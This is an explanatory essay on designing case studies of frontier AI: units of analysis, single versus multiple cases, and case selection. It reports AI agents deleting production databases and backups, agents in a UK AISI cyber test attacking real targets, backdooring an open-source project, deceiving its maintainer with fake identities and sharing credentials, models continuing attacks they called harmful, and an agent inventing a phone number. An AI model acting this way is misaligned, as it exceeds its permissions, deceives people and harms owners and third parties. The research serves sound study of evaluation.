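# Case study design for evaluating frontier AI systems: single versus multiple cases

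## What a case study is, and why frontier AI is often studied this way

A case study closely examines one instance of something, or a few, to learn about the wider class it belongs to. The method is old in medicine, where doctors write up single patients, and in political science, where whole books deal with one revolution. Researchers now use it on frontier AI, meaning today's most capable general-purpose AI systems. For example, they follow one AI agent through a two-week programming project or reconstruct one accident from its logs. Most of the thinking about how to do case studies well, and about when a single case is enough, comes from the social sciences and predates these systems by decades.

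The political scientist John Gerring (2004), in *What Is a Case Study and What Is It Good for?*, called the term "a definitional morass" and proposed defining it narrowly as the intensive study of a single unit (what most other writers call a case) in order to understand a larger class of similar units. By this definition, an investigation into who should pay for an accident becomes a case study only when somebody uses it to learn about other accidents. Gerring concedes that most works address both the one instance and the class, and that readers often struggle to tell which claims concern which.

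### One deleted database

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and executes software commands by itself. According to founder Jer Crane's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, one such agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs rental businesses, on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and it deleted the data and the backups with a single call to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written summary in the OECD's international incident database.

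The PocketOS deletion is a *case*, one bounded instance studied as an example of something wider. E-International Relations' *The Advantages and Limitations of Single Case Study Analysis* quotes the methodologist Robert Stake, who describes the object of a case study as "a specific, unique, bounded system". The researcher has to decide where the bounds are. This case could begin with the agent's first command that day, or months earlier, when somebody decided where to keep the backups.

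The *population* is the set of all instances the conclusion is meant to cover, and the facts of the incident do not settle what it is. Green, Hanckel and colleagues (2022), in *Case study research and causal inference*, a review of case studies in public health, urge researchers to consider what population their case is a case "of". PocketOS could equally be a case of AI agents that exceed their instructions or of cloud storage that one careless command can destroy. Crane leans towards the storage explanation. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, he stressed that Railway's interface let one call wipe a volume without any confirmation, that the backups sat on the same volume as the live data, and that broadly scoped access tokens let the agent reach from a test environment into the real one. If he is right, other firms that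 store data this way have the most to learn from the incident, whichever agent they use.

All those details are *within-case evidence*, or evidence of how events unfolded inside one case. An investigator can use it to ask whether a confirmation prompt would have stopped the deletion. Gerring points out that an investigator who reasons this way is already making several comparisons, because they consider the database before and after the command and also imagine the before and after if the prompt had existed.

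Some within-case evidence is weaker than it looks. For example, the agent afterwards wrote an explanation in which it said it had guessed instead of verifying and had broken its own rules. Green and colleagues warn that participants' accounts of causes are not in themselves evidence of causes, since participants may not know what would have happened otherwise. That warning applies at least as strongly to a language model's after-the-event explanation.

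*Cross-case comparison* means drawing inferences from similarities and differences between cases, and other deletions can be compared with this one. In July 2025, an agent made by the company Replit wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives during a declared freeze on changes (Fortune, 2025). TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes a third incident, in which Anthropic's agent Claude Code deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, an online course provider. The cloud host, Amazon's AWS, restored the data within 24 hours.

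Together, the three incidents show that the failure is not limited to one product. The quick recovery at DataTalks.Club also suggests that the severity of the damage depends heavily on storage arrangements. Readers can't estimate a failure rate from the three deletions, though, because the reports omit all the runs in which nothing went wrong.

### Models, runs and transcripts

Five terms recur in any study of this kind.

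- A *model* is the trained network that takes in text or images and produces output; Claude Opus 4.6 is one.
- A *checkpoint* is a saved version of a model from one point in its training.
- A *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, as Cursor did at PocketOS.
- A *run* is one execution of an agent on a task, from start to stop.
- A *transcript* is the record of what the agent wrote and did during a run.

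Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes an agent's transcript from the outcome. The transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. The guide also notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and scaffold together, so blaming Claude Opus 4.6 alone for the PocketOS deletion overlooks the scaffold.

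### Yin's four designs

The best-known classification of case studies comes from the American social scientist Robert Yin, in *Case Study Research* (third edition, 2003). He classifies designs by whether the researcher studies one case or several, and by whether the researcher treats each case as a whole (a holistic design) or also analyses smaller units inside it (an embedded design). A study of the deleted databases could use any of the four resulting designs.

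| | Holistic: the case as a whole | Embedded: smaller units inside the case as well |
|---|---|---|
| **Single case** | The PocketOS deletion as one event, from the assigned task to the recovery | The PocketOS deletion, plus a classification of every command the agent issued that day |
| **Multiple cases** | PocketOS, Replit and DataTalks.Club, compared incident by incident | The same three incidents, with every command classified in each and the patterns then compared |

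The embedded column separates the *unit of analysis*, the kind of thing the study draws its conclusion about, from the *unit of observation*, the kind of thing it records data on. The two are easy to confuse. A researcher may record data on 400 commands and still draw a conclusion about one incident.

Yin describes how holistic and embedded studies can each go wrong. Holistic studies tend to stay abstract, as when a researcher concludes that the agent "lacked judgement" without measuring anything. Their question can also shift unnoticed, from why the agent issued the command to why the firm had no separate backups. If that happens, Yin advises starting again with a new design. In an embedded study, the researcher can get absorbed in the 400 commands and never return to the incident, which becomes background to a study of commands.

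Published work on AI fits the grid reasonably well. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) report a single case with a small embedded analysis in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They gave one agent the job of building a simple iPhone app and getting it into Apple's App Store, and it succeeded. They also examined the five times a human had to step in, and judged that four were caused by Apple's rules, their own release procedure or a software crash, and one by the agent's failure to find credentials it already had.

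*Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* (2026) is an example of a multiple-case design. It draws on four user studies of products ranging from in-car voice assistants to image generators for designers. Its researchers chose the four to allow comparison, not to maximise the number of problems they found. They had also taken part in the studies, so they had inside knowledge of every design decision but were reviewing their own work. Yin would also want a theory to predict the result of each added case in advance.

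### Benchmarks, trials and case studies

Most published numbers about AI capability come from benchmarks, which are large sets of tasks with fixed success criteria. Software runs the agent on each task, a grading program checks the result, and the developer or tester reports an average. To turn the PocketOS problem into a benchmark, one might write 500 database-maintenance tasks, run the agent on throwaway copies of the database, and have a script check after each run whether the data still exist. The score would be the share of runs that end with the database intact. A benchmark is the right tool for measuring how often an agent succeeds at tasks like these and whether it does better than another agent.

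An average score can hide how inconsistent an agent is. According to Anthropic's guide, an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). Automatic grading can also be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 once "failed" a flight-booking problem because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks overstate ability because any task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train for, and that they understate it when a capable agent gets stuck on something incidental, such as a CAPTCHA.

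A randomised trial, by contrast, estimates how much a given change alters an outcome on average. To find out whether a confirmation prompt prevents deletions, Railway could randomly choose which customers get the prompt and compare deletion rates between the two groups. Because chance alone decides who gets the prompt, the groups should not differ systematically in anything else, so the difference in deletion rates is an unbiased estimate of the prompt's effect. Green and colleagues say that trials top conventional rankings of evidence because they provide unbiased estimates and their results can be extrapolated to a larger population.

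For rare harms the numbers are forbidding. Suppose, purely for illustration, that agents delete a production database in one run out of 10,000 and that the prompt halves the rate. With the usual settings (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of runs needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two deletion rates. With p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.00005, n comes to about 470,000. Testers can shrink that figure by building environments in which deletion is much more likely, but then they are no longer sampling from ordinary deployments.

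Case studies suit "how" and "why" questions, which Yin treats as the sign to use one. Green and colleagues give an example from Burkina Faso. Impact evaluations had suggested that combining performance-based pay for clinics with help for poor patients typically failed to make health care fairer. A case study of that country alone traced the chain of events and found problems that even a precise estimate of the average effect would not have shown: eligible patients had not received the cards they needed, clinics got their money late, and nobody had dealt with the other costs that the poorest faced in reaching care.

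Case studies are poor at estimating how large an effect is or how common an event is. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations like theirs cannot rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ by more than two different agents do. Gerring considers these affinities rather than laws, and thinks case studies and large-sample research complement each other. The App Store experiment supports his view. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up, and a grader that checked only whether the app was published would have recorded a success. The researchers found the invented number by reading the logs, but they would need a larger sample to estimate how often agents do such things.

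### Why case studies are common in frontier AI

Few companies build frontier models. Kapoor and colleagues describe ten open-world evaluations, their term for small-sample tests on long, messy, realistic tasks. In at least eight, the agents ran on models from Anthropic or OpenAI. For a question about the developers themselves, such as how they decide that a model is safe to release, the whole population is a handful of firms, so it makes sense to study each one closely.

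Long runs are expensive. The App Store experiment cost about $1,000, and an engineer at Anthropic spent about $20,000 having agents write a C compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Repeating each a hundred times would cost about $100,000 and $2 million respectively. The App Store experiment might have been done for less, since building and submitting the app cost only $25 and nearly all the rest was spent checking Apple's review queue for ten days. Kapoor and colleagues think changes to the scaffold could have cut the total tenfold. The time of people qualified to read the results may be a tighter limit than money, because transcripts of long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process.

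Serious incidents are rare, at least in public view, and researchers can't produce them on demand, so they study the ones that have happened, using whatever records survive.

Models also go out of date quickly. In the same set of ten evaluations, the agents that built a web browser in January 2026 ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and a long programming run one month later used GPT-5.3 Codex. By the time a year-long trial finished, many users would have left the system it tested. Several prominent benchmarks have also needed successors within the past two years. A case study can be finished in weeks, though this speed does not make its findings more general.

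Case studies of frontier AI face two difficulties. The available cases often share models, training data, tools and testers, so a second case may add much less information than it appears to. Developers also control access to the models, records and staff, which gives them a lot of influence over what outsiders can study.

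## What counts as one unit: run, model, system, incident or developer

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed that some agents in one of its tests had targeted real people and organisations on the internet. The agents' task was to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated computer network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran the challenge 122 times across seven models and found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, spread across 10 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it.

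This counts as 19 actions, 10 runs, two models or one exercise, depending on the unit. All four counts are correct, but they support different conclusions.

### Data at one level, conclusions at another

About 8% of the 122 runs included unsanctioned actions, but the rate differed widely between the seven models. UK AISI ran Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model for cybersecurity work, 43 times, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of those runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of 35 runs, or 3%. The other five models had 44 runs between them and no catalogued actions. The overall rate therefore mostly reflects how many times the testers happened to run each model. With the same rates for each model but only ten runs of Mythos 5, it would have been about 3.5%.

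The ecological fallacy is inferring something about the members of a group from data on the whole group. People also make the opposite mistake, sometimes called the atomistic fallacy, of inferring something about the group from data on individual members. A researcher who reads the worst transcript sees an agent deceive people many times, and may conclude that Mythos 5 is a deceptive model. But those observations all come from one run, and in 34 of its 43 runs Mythos 5 took no catalogued unsanctioned action.

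A study can use several levels as long as each question has its own. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (Calboreanu, 2026) reports an audit of the written instructions for a working system of seven AI agents, about 7,150 lines in eight files. Claude agents searched the files for contradictions and outdated references, and the search resumed after each batch of fixes. The audit recorded 51 defects and stopped when the ninth round found no more.

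Calboreanu names the instruction files and the audit process as the unit of analysis, then measures at two levels. He uses the 51 individual findings to examine what kinds of defect turned up late, and the nine audit rounds to examine how the audit converged. The rounds turned up 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects. For any claim about multi-agent systems in general, the sample size is one, so Calboreanu presents the percentages as descriptive only.

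The nine rounds are weaker evidence than nine repeated measurements would be, because the search method changed along the way. A drop from 12 defects to 2 could mean cleaner files or a different search, and Calboreanu says the curve describes both processes together. A companion paper on the same system also reports 51 findings, which could mislead anyone combining results. The match is a coincidence, and the companion paper's findings are security flaws that human reviewers found in code.

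### Actions, runs and checkpoints

An action is the smallest unit anyone is likely to count. It suits claims about types of conduct, such as which types a given safeguard would have blocked, but the line between one action and the next is close to arbitrary. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that one run placed the same malicious file in 145 code repositories. UK AISI counted only 19 actions in the whole exercise, so it must have counted many separate commands as one "action". Another analyst might group the commands differently and count 12 actions, or 200. UK AISI also warns that the 19 "were not separate incidents".

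It would help to have written rules for where one action ends and the next begins, and a second person applying them. Even then, some judgements are harder to reproduce than others. In a check on 18 of the defects in the prompt audit, Calboreanu found that raters agreed well on the category of defect (a kappa score of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on its severity (0.46).

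A run is the natural unit for claims about frequency, because testers can repeat it and count how often something happens. This works well as long as runs don't affect each other, but in this exercise they did. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed those instructions. Agents in three other runs, including the GPT-5.6 Sol run, used a login credential that a Mythos 5 agent had left in public, according to The Hacker News. The only OpenAI run in the tally was therefore partly a consequence of an Anthropic run, and these data don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have gone out of scope without that credential.

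Runs can also branch. During a long run, the agent's software periodically condenses the earlier work into a summary, and the agent continues from there. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, UK AISI's follow-up to the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used these summaries to replay the worst run. They edited the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code to include evidence that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they let Mythos 5 continue while another program simulated the internet's responses. After 16 such edits, it still attacked in every sample. After they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

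Those 25 samples are all continuations of one run. They are good evidence about how Mythos 5 behaves at that point in that task, but we can't infer much from the 3 out of 25 about how often it would get into such a position. The same researchers built a separate evaluation of 100 simulated scenarios for the wider question.

A checkpoint is the right unit for claims about training, such as when a behavior first appeared. Outsiders usually see only a product name, which can cover several checkpoints. One of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database in April also ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone who counts these as two observations of one model assumes that nothing relevant changed between January and April.

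### Models, systems and deployments

The model is the right unit for claims about a tendency that training produced and that should persist when the surrounding software changes. To test such a claim, researchers hold the setup fixed and swap the model. Järviniemi and colleagues did this with seven models, and six frequently continued an attack under conditions in which they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

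Using the model as a unit is difficult because names and trained networks don't match one to one. Suppose a developer sells the same network under two names, as a restricted-access edition without filters on hacking and a general edition with them. In a study of whether training made the network inclined to deceive, the two editions are one unit, and counting them separately would count the same evidence twice. They are two units if the study asks whether a customer could use the product to break into a company, because the filters may prevent this in the general edition.

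Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) describes the model as the engine and the system as the complete product around it, including its tools, filters and access to company data. The same weakness looks different at the two levels. A model may make up a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot built on it may make up a refund policy. Good benchmark scores for the model don't guarantee that the product is fit for use, because the model may still fail when connected to specialised data or a long workflow.

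The UK test shows why this matters for claims about products. To measure the most the models could do, UK AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and actions, and gave the agents open internet access. Nobody can buy the models in that configuration, so the 21% figure for Mythos 5 isn't the failure rate of any product on sale. The rate could be higher or lower with the filters on and an ordinary task.

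It is also hard to decide what counts as part of a system. An agent may rely on another company's search tool, memories from earlier sessions, or other agents. Singapore AISI recommends reproducing tools, memory and filters faithfully in the test environment, which in effect treats them all as part of the system. That seems right for claims about what users will experience, but it makes each system nearly unique.

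A deployment is narrower still, being one system used in one organisation with particular data, permissions and users. PocketOS was a deployment, and the argument that its backups were in the wrong place is about how that deployment was set up. Deployments are the units a firm's managers can most easily change. It is hard to tell where one deployment ends and another begins, mainly because integrations and habits of use change after launch. A deployment that researchers studied in May may be rather different by September, even if nobody has changed the model. Singapore AISI adds that test results are difficult to compare across deployments because they depend so heavily on context.

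### Incidents

An incident is a unit that someone selected because something went wrong. It suits claims about how failures unfold, who notices them and what limits the damage. Two public collections define the boundaries of an incident differently.

The AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, separates incidents from reports. A report is a document, usually a news article, and the editors file all reports on the same event under one incident number. The Live Science and TechSpot articles about PocketOS would therefore count as two reports of one incident, and a researcher who counted reports would be measuring press attention rather than the number of incidents.

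*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a 2024 paper from the OECD, whose database recorded the PocketOS deletion, defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, human rights or other legal rights, property, communities or the environment. If the event could plausibly have led to such harm but didn't, the OECD calls it a hazard.

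Under the OECD's definition, a series of events involving several systems can be a single incident, so all 19 actions in the UK case can count as one. UK AISI declared the affair a security incident but found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, so by that definition the affair may be a hazard rather than an incident. The AI Incident Database also accepts near misses, so it could list the affair as an incident. A researcher comparing totals from the two collections would need to know about this difference.

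Even with a settled definition, the count depends on which records people search. In July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

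Three in 141,000 is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The wider search included training environments, tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of sub-agents, to which an agent delegates part of its work. Many of these presumably offered no chance to break into anything, so neither fraction measures how often Claude breaks into real systems when it can. The denominator for that rate would be the number of cyber-test runs in which the model had internet access by mistake.

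### The developer

The best-known argument for treating the developer as the unit comes from law. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI rules should apply to large developers, and that a particular model's properties should not decide who is covered.

The main example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that targeted models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Shortly after the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, which gets better results when it has more computing power and time to work on an answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold, yet it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. The threshold was based on the assumption that capability comes mainly from the amount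 of training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also think training compute would be awkward to define. They ask whether it should include the computing power used to generate artificial training data, and whether a training run that crashes and restarts from an earlier checkpoint should count twice. They would rather apply the rules to firms whose annual spending on AI research or computing is above a set level, which would cover perhaps five to ten companies in the United States.

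Another part of their argument, that some risks don't belong to any one model, applies more directly to research. A developer might handle its secret algorithms carelessly, or fail to notice an insider sabotaging its safety systems. The transcripts Anthropic missed are a similar example. Its first search was incomplete, which is a fact about the company's procedures that no amount of testing Claude Opus 4.6 would have revealed.

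The developer is too coarse a unit for claims about behaviour. In the replay experiment, four Anthropic models (Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) frequently attacked despite saying that attacking would cause harm, while a fifth, Opus 5.5, produced no attacks. A study that recorded only the developer couldn't detect this exception. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5 held back partly because it recognised that it might be in an alignment test, so the real difference may be smaller than it looks, but checking this also requires data on individual models.

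This objection seems decisive for claims about what models do but weak for claims about how companies decide, monitor and respond. Ball and Ramakrishnan would probably accept that. They want to reduce the role of model-based rules without abolishing them, and their argument is about whom a law should cover, not what a researcher should count.

### Counting the 122 runs four ways

| Unit counted | Result | Tempting conclusion |
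|---|---|---|
| Action | 19 in all: 17 by Mythos 5, 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol | Mythos 5 was responsible for 89% of the problem |
| Run | 10 of 122: Mythos 5 in 9 of 43, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, other models in 0 of 44 | Mythos 5 goes out of scope about seven times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Model | 2 of 7 | Most models behave well |
| Whole exercise | 1 of 1 | Tests with open internet access and no filters are dangerous |

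The Hacker News calls 17 against 2 "a count, not a rate", and notes that the two models may not have faced the same conditions. UK AISI's run totals do give rates, of 21% and 3%. If the two models were equally prone and all 78 runs were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time, by Fisher's exact test (a standard calculation for small counts). But the runs weren't independent, as the shared credential shows, and the exercise used two different simulated networks. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed within the rules. If Mythos 5 had more of those runs, some of the gap is due to the prompt.

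Counting runs also shows that the actions were more spread out than UK AISI's description suggests. It attributes the 19 actions primarily to "a single sustained line of activity by one agent", but nine Mythos 5 runs contained at least one action. If each action belongs to only one run, the busiest run had at most nine of Mythos 5's 17 actions, because the other eight runs had at least one each. Under these conditions, Mythos 5 went out of scope in some way fairly often, though the most elaborate deception was not common.

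"Two of seven models" is the least informative row. If the other five models' 44 runs were spread evenly, each model would have about nine. A model as prone to incidents as Mythos 5 would get through nine independent runs without one about 12% of the time, and a model as prone as GPT-5.6 Sol would do so about 77% of the time. The five models' clean records are therefore weak evidence that they are any safer. The later finding that six of seven models attacked doesn't resolve this, because the replay started each model from Mythos 5's position, with the attack already planned. It tested whether a model would continue such an attack, whereas in the original exercise the agent also had to think of it.

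The exercise as a whole counts as one observation. All 122 runs had open internet access and none had the usual filters, so the exercise can't show how much either condition contributed, however many runs it included.

### Choosing the level

For most of the claims above, a workable rule is to choose the level that the claim is about and at which the suspected cause operates. If the claim is that Mythos 5 is more prone to this conduct than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the suspected cause is training, then the units are the two models and the runs are repeated measurements of each. More runs under matched conditions would make that comparison more precise, but a claim about Anthropic's models against OpenAI's would need more models from each company. If the claim is that open internet access leads agents to misbehave, the suspected cause operates at the level of the test's set-up, and the next step is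 to run the same challenge with restricted access.

All four incidents that Anthropic found in its own records occurred in tests built by one outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. The Hacker News identifies the firm behind the first three as Irregular, and reports that OpenAI disclosed an incident in an environment run by the same firm. Sorting these incidents by developer would separate events that probably share a cause. Under the rule, the unit for a claim about how isolated tests come to be connected to the internet should therefore be the testing environment, or the firm that built it.

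The rule helps less when the cause lies between units. The agents that picked up another agent's credential were responding to something outside their own runs, so the group of connected runs is a better unit for studying them, as it is for the agents in the Hugging Face incident. The claim and the cause can also be at different levels. If a faulty prompt explains part of Mythos 5's record, a researcher can narrow the claim to agents given that prompt, or collect enough runs with and without it to separate the prompt's effect from the model's.

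Researchers often begin a case study without knowing the cause, so they have to guess which unit to study and be willing to change it. In the UK follow-up, Järviniemi and colleagues first suspected that Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought its targets were simulated. That cause would lie within a single run, so they varied the information available in the run. The model went on attacking even when the summary contained strong evidence that the targets were real. This pointed towards training, and they suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Testing this would mean treating the training process as the unit, and they note that it would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

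## What a single case can establish

A single case can establish that something is possible. When Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to get an iPhone app into the App Store, they studied one attempt, and its success showed that an agent can do this. With good records, a single case can also support an account of how the agent succeeded, but it provides little evidence of how often agents would succeed if they tried.

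### The argument for one case

Social scientists have often dismissed single cases. In 1966 the psychologist Donald Campbell and a co-author wrote that such studies had "almost no scientific value" and that it was close to unethical to accept them as education dissertations. In *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, the planning scholar Flyvbjerg (2006) recounts that Campbell had changed his mind by 1975. Flyvbjerg argues that researchers can often generalise from one case, depending on which case it is and how they chose it.

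The argument rests on three premises.

1. One counterexample refutes a universal claim.
2. Some cases are harder tests of a theory than others, and the result of a hard test is informative about easier cases too.
3. A single case contains many observations, and rival explanations of the case predict different ones.

If these hold, one well-chosen case can refute a claim that something never happens, change how much confidence a theory deserves, and help decide between explanations of an event.

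One counterexample is logically enough to refute a universal claim, as in the philosopher Karl Popper's example of a black swan refuting "all swans are white". Finding a universal claim worth refuting is harder. Flyvbjerg found business leaders in the Danish city of Aalborg making illicit deals with officials to block competition, and he says this falsified the economists' model of free markets. But few economists would claim that firms compete freely in every town. "No current AI agent can do this" is a better target, because it is universal and people do say such things.

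The idea of a hard test comes from the political scientist Harry Eckstein, who in 1975 described the *crucial case* as one that a theory must fit to be believed, or would be very unlikely to fit unless it were true. Researchers now usually speak of "most likely" and "least likely" cases. A theory that fails in a most likely case, where everything favours it, probably has problems elsewhere too, while success in a least likely case, where everything is against it, suggests that it probably holds in easier ones. In Flyvbjerg's example, a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents caused brain damage in workers picked one workplace that followed all the safety regulations. Finding damage there would have made damage likely at less careful firms too.

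This reasoning holds only if the case really is a hard one. Flyvbjerg chose Aalborg because rational planning was stronger there than anywhere else in Denmark, so if planners gave way to powerful interests in Aalborg, they would probably do so everywhere. Halfway through the study, he discovered that the local chamber of commerce was also much stronger than its counterparts elsewhere. Aalborg was therefore an extreme case of both planning and business power, and he could no longer infer from it that planners in other towns would give way too.

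He also cites the physics demonstration in which a feather and a piece of metal fall at the same speed in a vacuum, which established the result for nearly all materials. One demonstration was enough partly because a feather in a vacuum falls the same way every time. An AI agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so even a perfectly chosen hard case produces a noisier result.

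Another objection to relying on many observations within one case is that researchers who work this closely find what they expected to find. Flyvbjerg replies that they typically report having had to abandon their preconceptions. But these are self-reports, so they shouldn't count for much. Publishing an agent's full logs is a better safeguard, since sceptical readers can search them for whatever the researcher overlooked.

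### Choosing the case

Yin gives five rationales for studying only one case, here in the wording of his later editions.

| Rationale | Why one case may be enough | Possible example in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | A theory makes a clear prediction about it | A database deletion at a firm that had taken every recommended precaution |
| Unusual | It departs sharply from the norm | The worst of UK AISI's 122 runs |
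| Common | It shows everyday conditions | An ordinary week's work by a coding agent at a software firm |
| Revelatory | Researchers can observe something previously closed to them | A developer's internal incident records, opened to an outsider |
| Longitudinal | The researcher can observe it at two or more times | One deployment followed through several model updates |

A revelatory case depends on somebody granting access, and with frontier AI that is usually the developer.

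*Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* (Seawright and Gerring, 2008) bases the choice of a case on its position in the population. Three of its seven methods (diverse, most similar and most different cases) need at least two cases. The other four can be used to pick just one.

- A *typical* case lies close to what an existing theory or statistical model predicts. It is a good place to check whether the supposed mechanism is really at work.
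- An *extreme* case lies far from the average on the cause or the outcome, measured in standard deviations. It suits open-ended exploration, provided the researcher remembers the ordinary cases in the background.
- A *deviant* case lies far from what the model predicts for it. Researchers study it to find a missing factor, and if they find one and add it to the model, the case stops being deviant.
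- An *influential* case is one whose removal would noticeably change the overall statistical result. Researchers study it to check that the result doesn't depend on an error.

Saudi Arabia is an extreme case in Seawright and Gerring's data on democracy and wealth. Its democracy score is −10, which is 1.84 standard deviations below the average of 2.76.

All of this assumes that the researcher knows something about the population. *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* calls it "a big assumption" that scholars know the universe of cases in advance, and for AI incidents it is usually false. Nobody has a list of all the runs in which agents had access to a production database, so nobody can say how typical PocketOS was. Even a complete list would not be enough to explain a particular case. Hertog, a political scientist, used simulations to show that statistical analysis of many cases permits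 no reliable conclusion about what caused the outcome in any one of them. A case may therefore match the model's prediction for reasons unrelated to the model.

Seawright and Gerring show why choosing cases at random, which would avoid these judgements, is risky in small samples. They had a computer draw 500 random samples of five cases from a population with values from 0 to 1. The sample averages had a standard deviation of 0.128, against 0.009 for samples of a thousand. By the same arithmetic, the standard deviation for a single random case is about 0.29.

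Herron and Quinn (2016), in *A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods*, simulated nine methods of selecting cases to estimate the average effect of a cause. Random, influential and diverse selection generally beat the rest, and Herron and Quinn recommend abandoning several common methods that work only in unusual situations. For a researcher who can study only one or two cases, a very simple method was competitive. It sorts the population into a two-by-two table by whether the cause and the outcome were present, then draws from the cell with the most cases.

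The two findings are compatible. One random case is an unreliable guide to a population, and many deliberate ways of choosing a case are no better. But Herron and Quinn's result assumes that case studies are more accurate than they usually are. *Case Selection*, a chapter in *Integrated Inferences*, an online book on causal models, explains that they gave the simulated researcher 10,000 units to choose from and let each case study reveal without error whether the cause had made a difference.

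The ranking of case types also depends on the study's purpose. Teaching slides from IQMR (2025), a training institute for qualitative methods, rate influential cases as only "mixed" for finding measurement errors, hidden common causes and intermediate steps. They rate cases with an extreme value of the cause as "good" for most of these tasks. Someone looking for an unknown problem and someone estimating the size of a known effect should probably pick different cases.

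Suppose a researcher uses the fullest-cell method to estimate how much confirmation prompts help prevent database deletions on average. If most systems have no prompt and most runs delete nothing, the fullest cell holds runs with no prompt and no deletion. The researcher should therefore look closely at one of these uneventful runs and ask what would have happened with a prompt. Hardly anyone does this, and published cases come almost entirely from the small cell where something went wrong. Those cases are useful for finding out how deletions happen, but they are a poor basis for estimating average effects.

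The Integrated Inferences chapter argues that no kind of case is best in general. In one of its examples, learning about a background condition settles whether the cause mattered in cases where the cause was present, but adds nothing in cases where it was absent. Under different assumptions about how the condition works, a case with neither the cause nor the outcome becomes informative, and a case with both becomes useless. The chapter recommends listing the possible findings in each candidate case and working out how each would change the answer before choosing.

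### An agent publishes an app

Kapoor and colleagues were mainly testing whether an agent could get through Apple's submission process, so they asked for a simple app. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw, on a virtual Mac with broad permissions, and gave the agent a GitHub account, an email account and an Apple developer account. The main criterion was whether the app was published. They also counted how many times a human had to step in and assessed whether a more capable agent could have avoided needing that help.

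The researchers did two dry runs before the real attempt, stopping before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. Setup took about eight hours of work and $50 in model fees. The agent then built a breathing-exercise app, wrote and hosted a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later.

Checking the review queue was expensive partly because the researchers had the agent check every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's default of thirty. Partway through the wait, the agent started delegating the checks to sub-agents and keeping shorter memory files without being told to, and its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3.

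The result refutes the claim that no current agent can build an app and get it through Apple's review with almost no help. The help consisted of five interventions, and Kapoor and colleagues blame the agent for only one, which involved lost credentials. They treat a scaffold crash as an infrastructure fault but say that this was a judgement call. A reader who regards the scaffold as part of the agent would count two agent failures.

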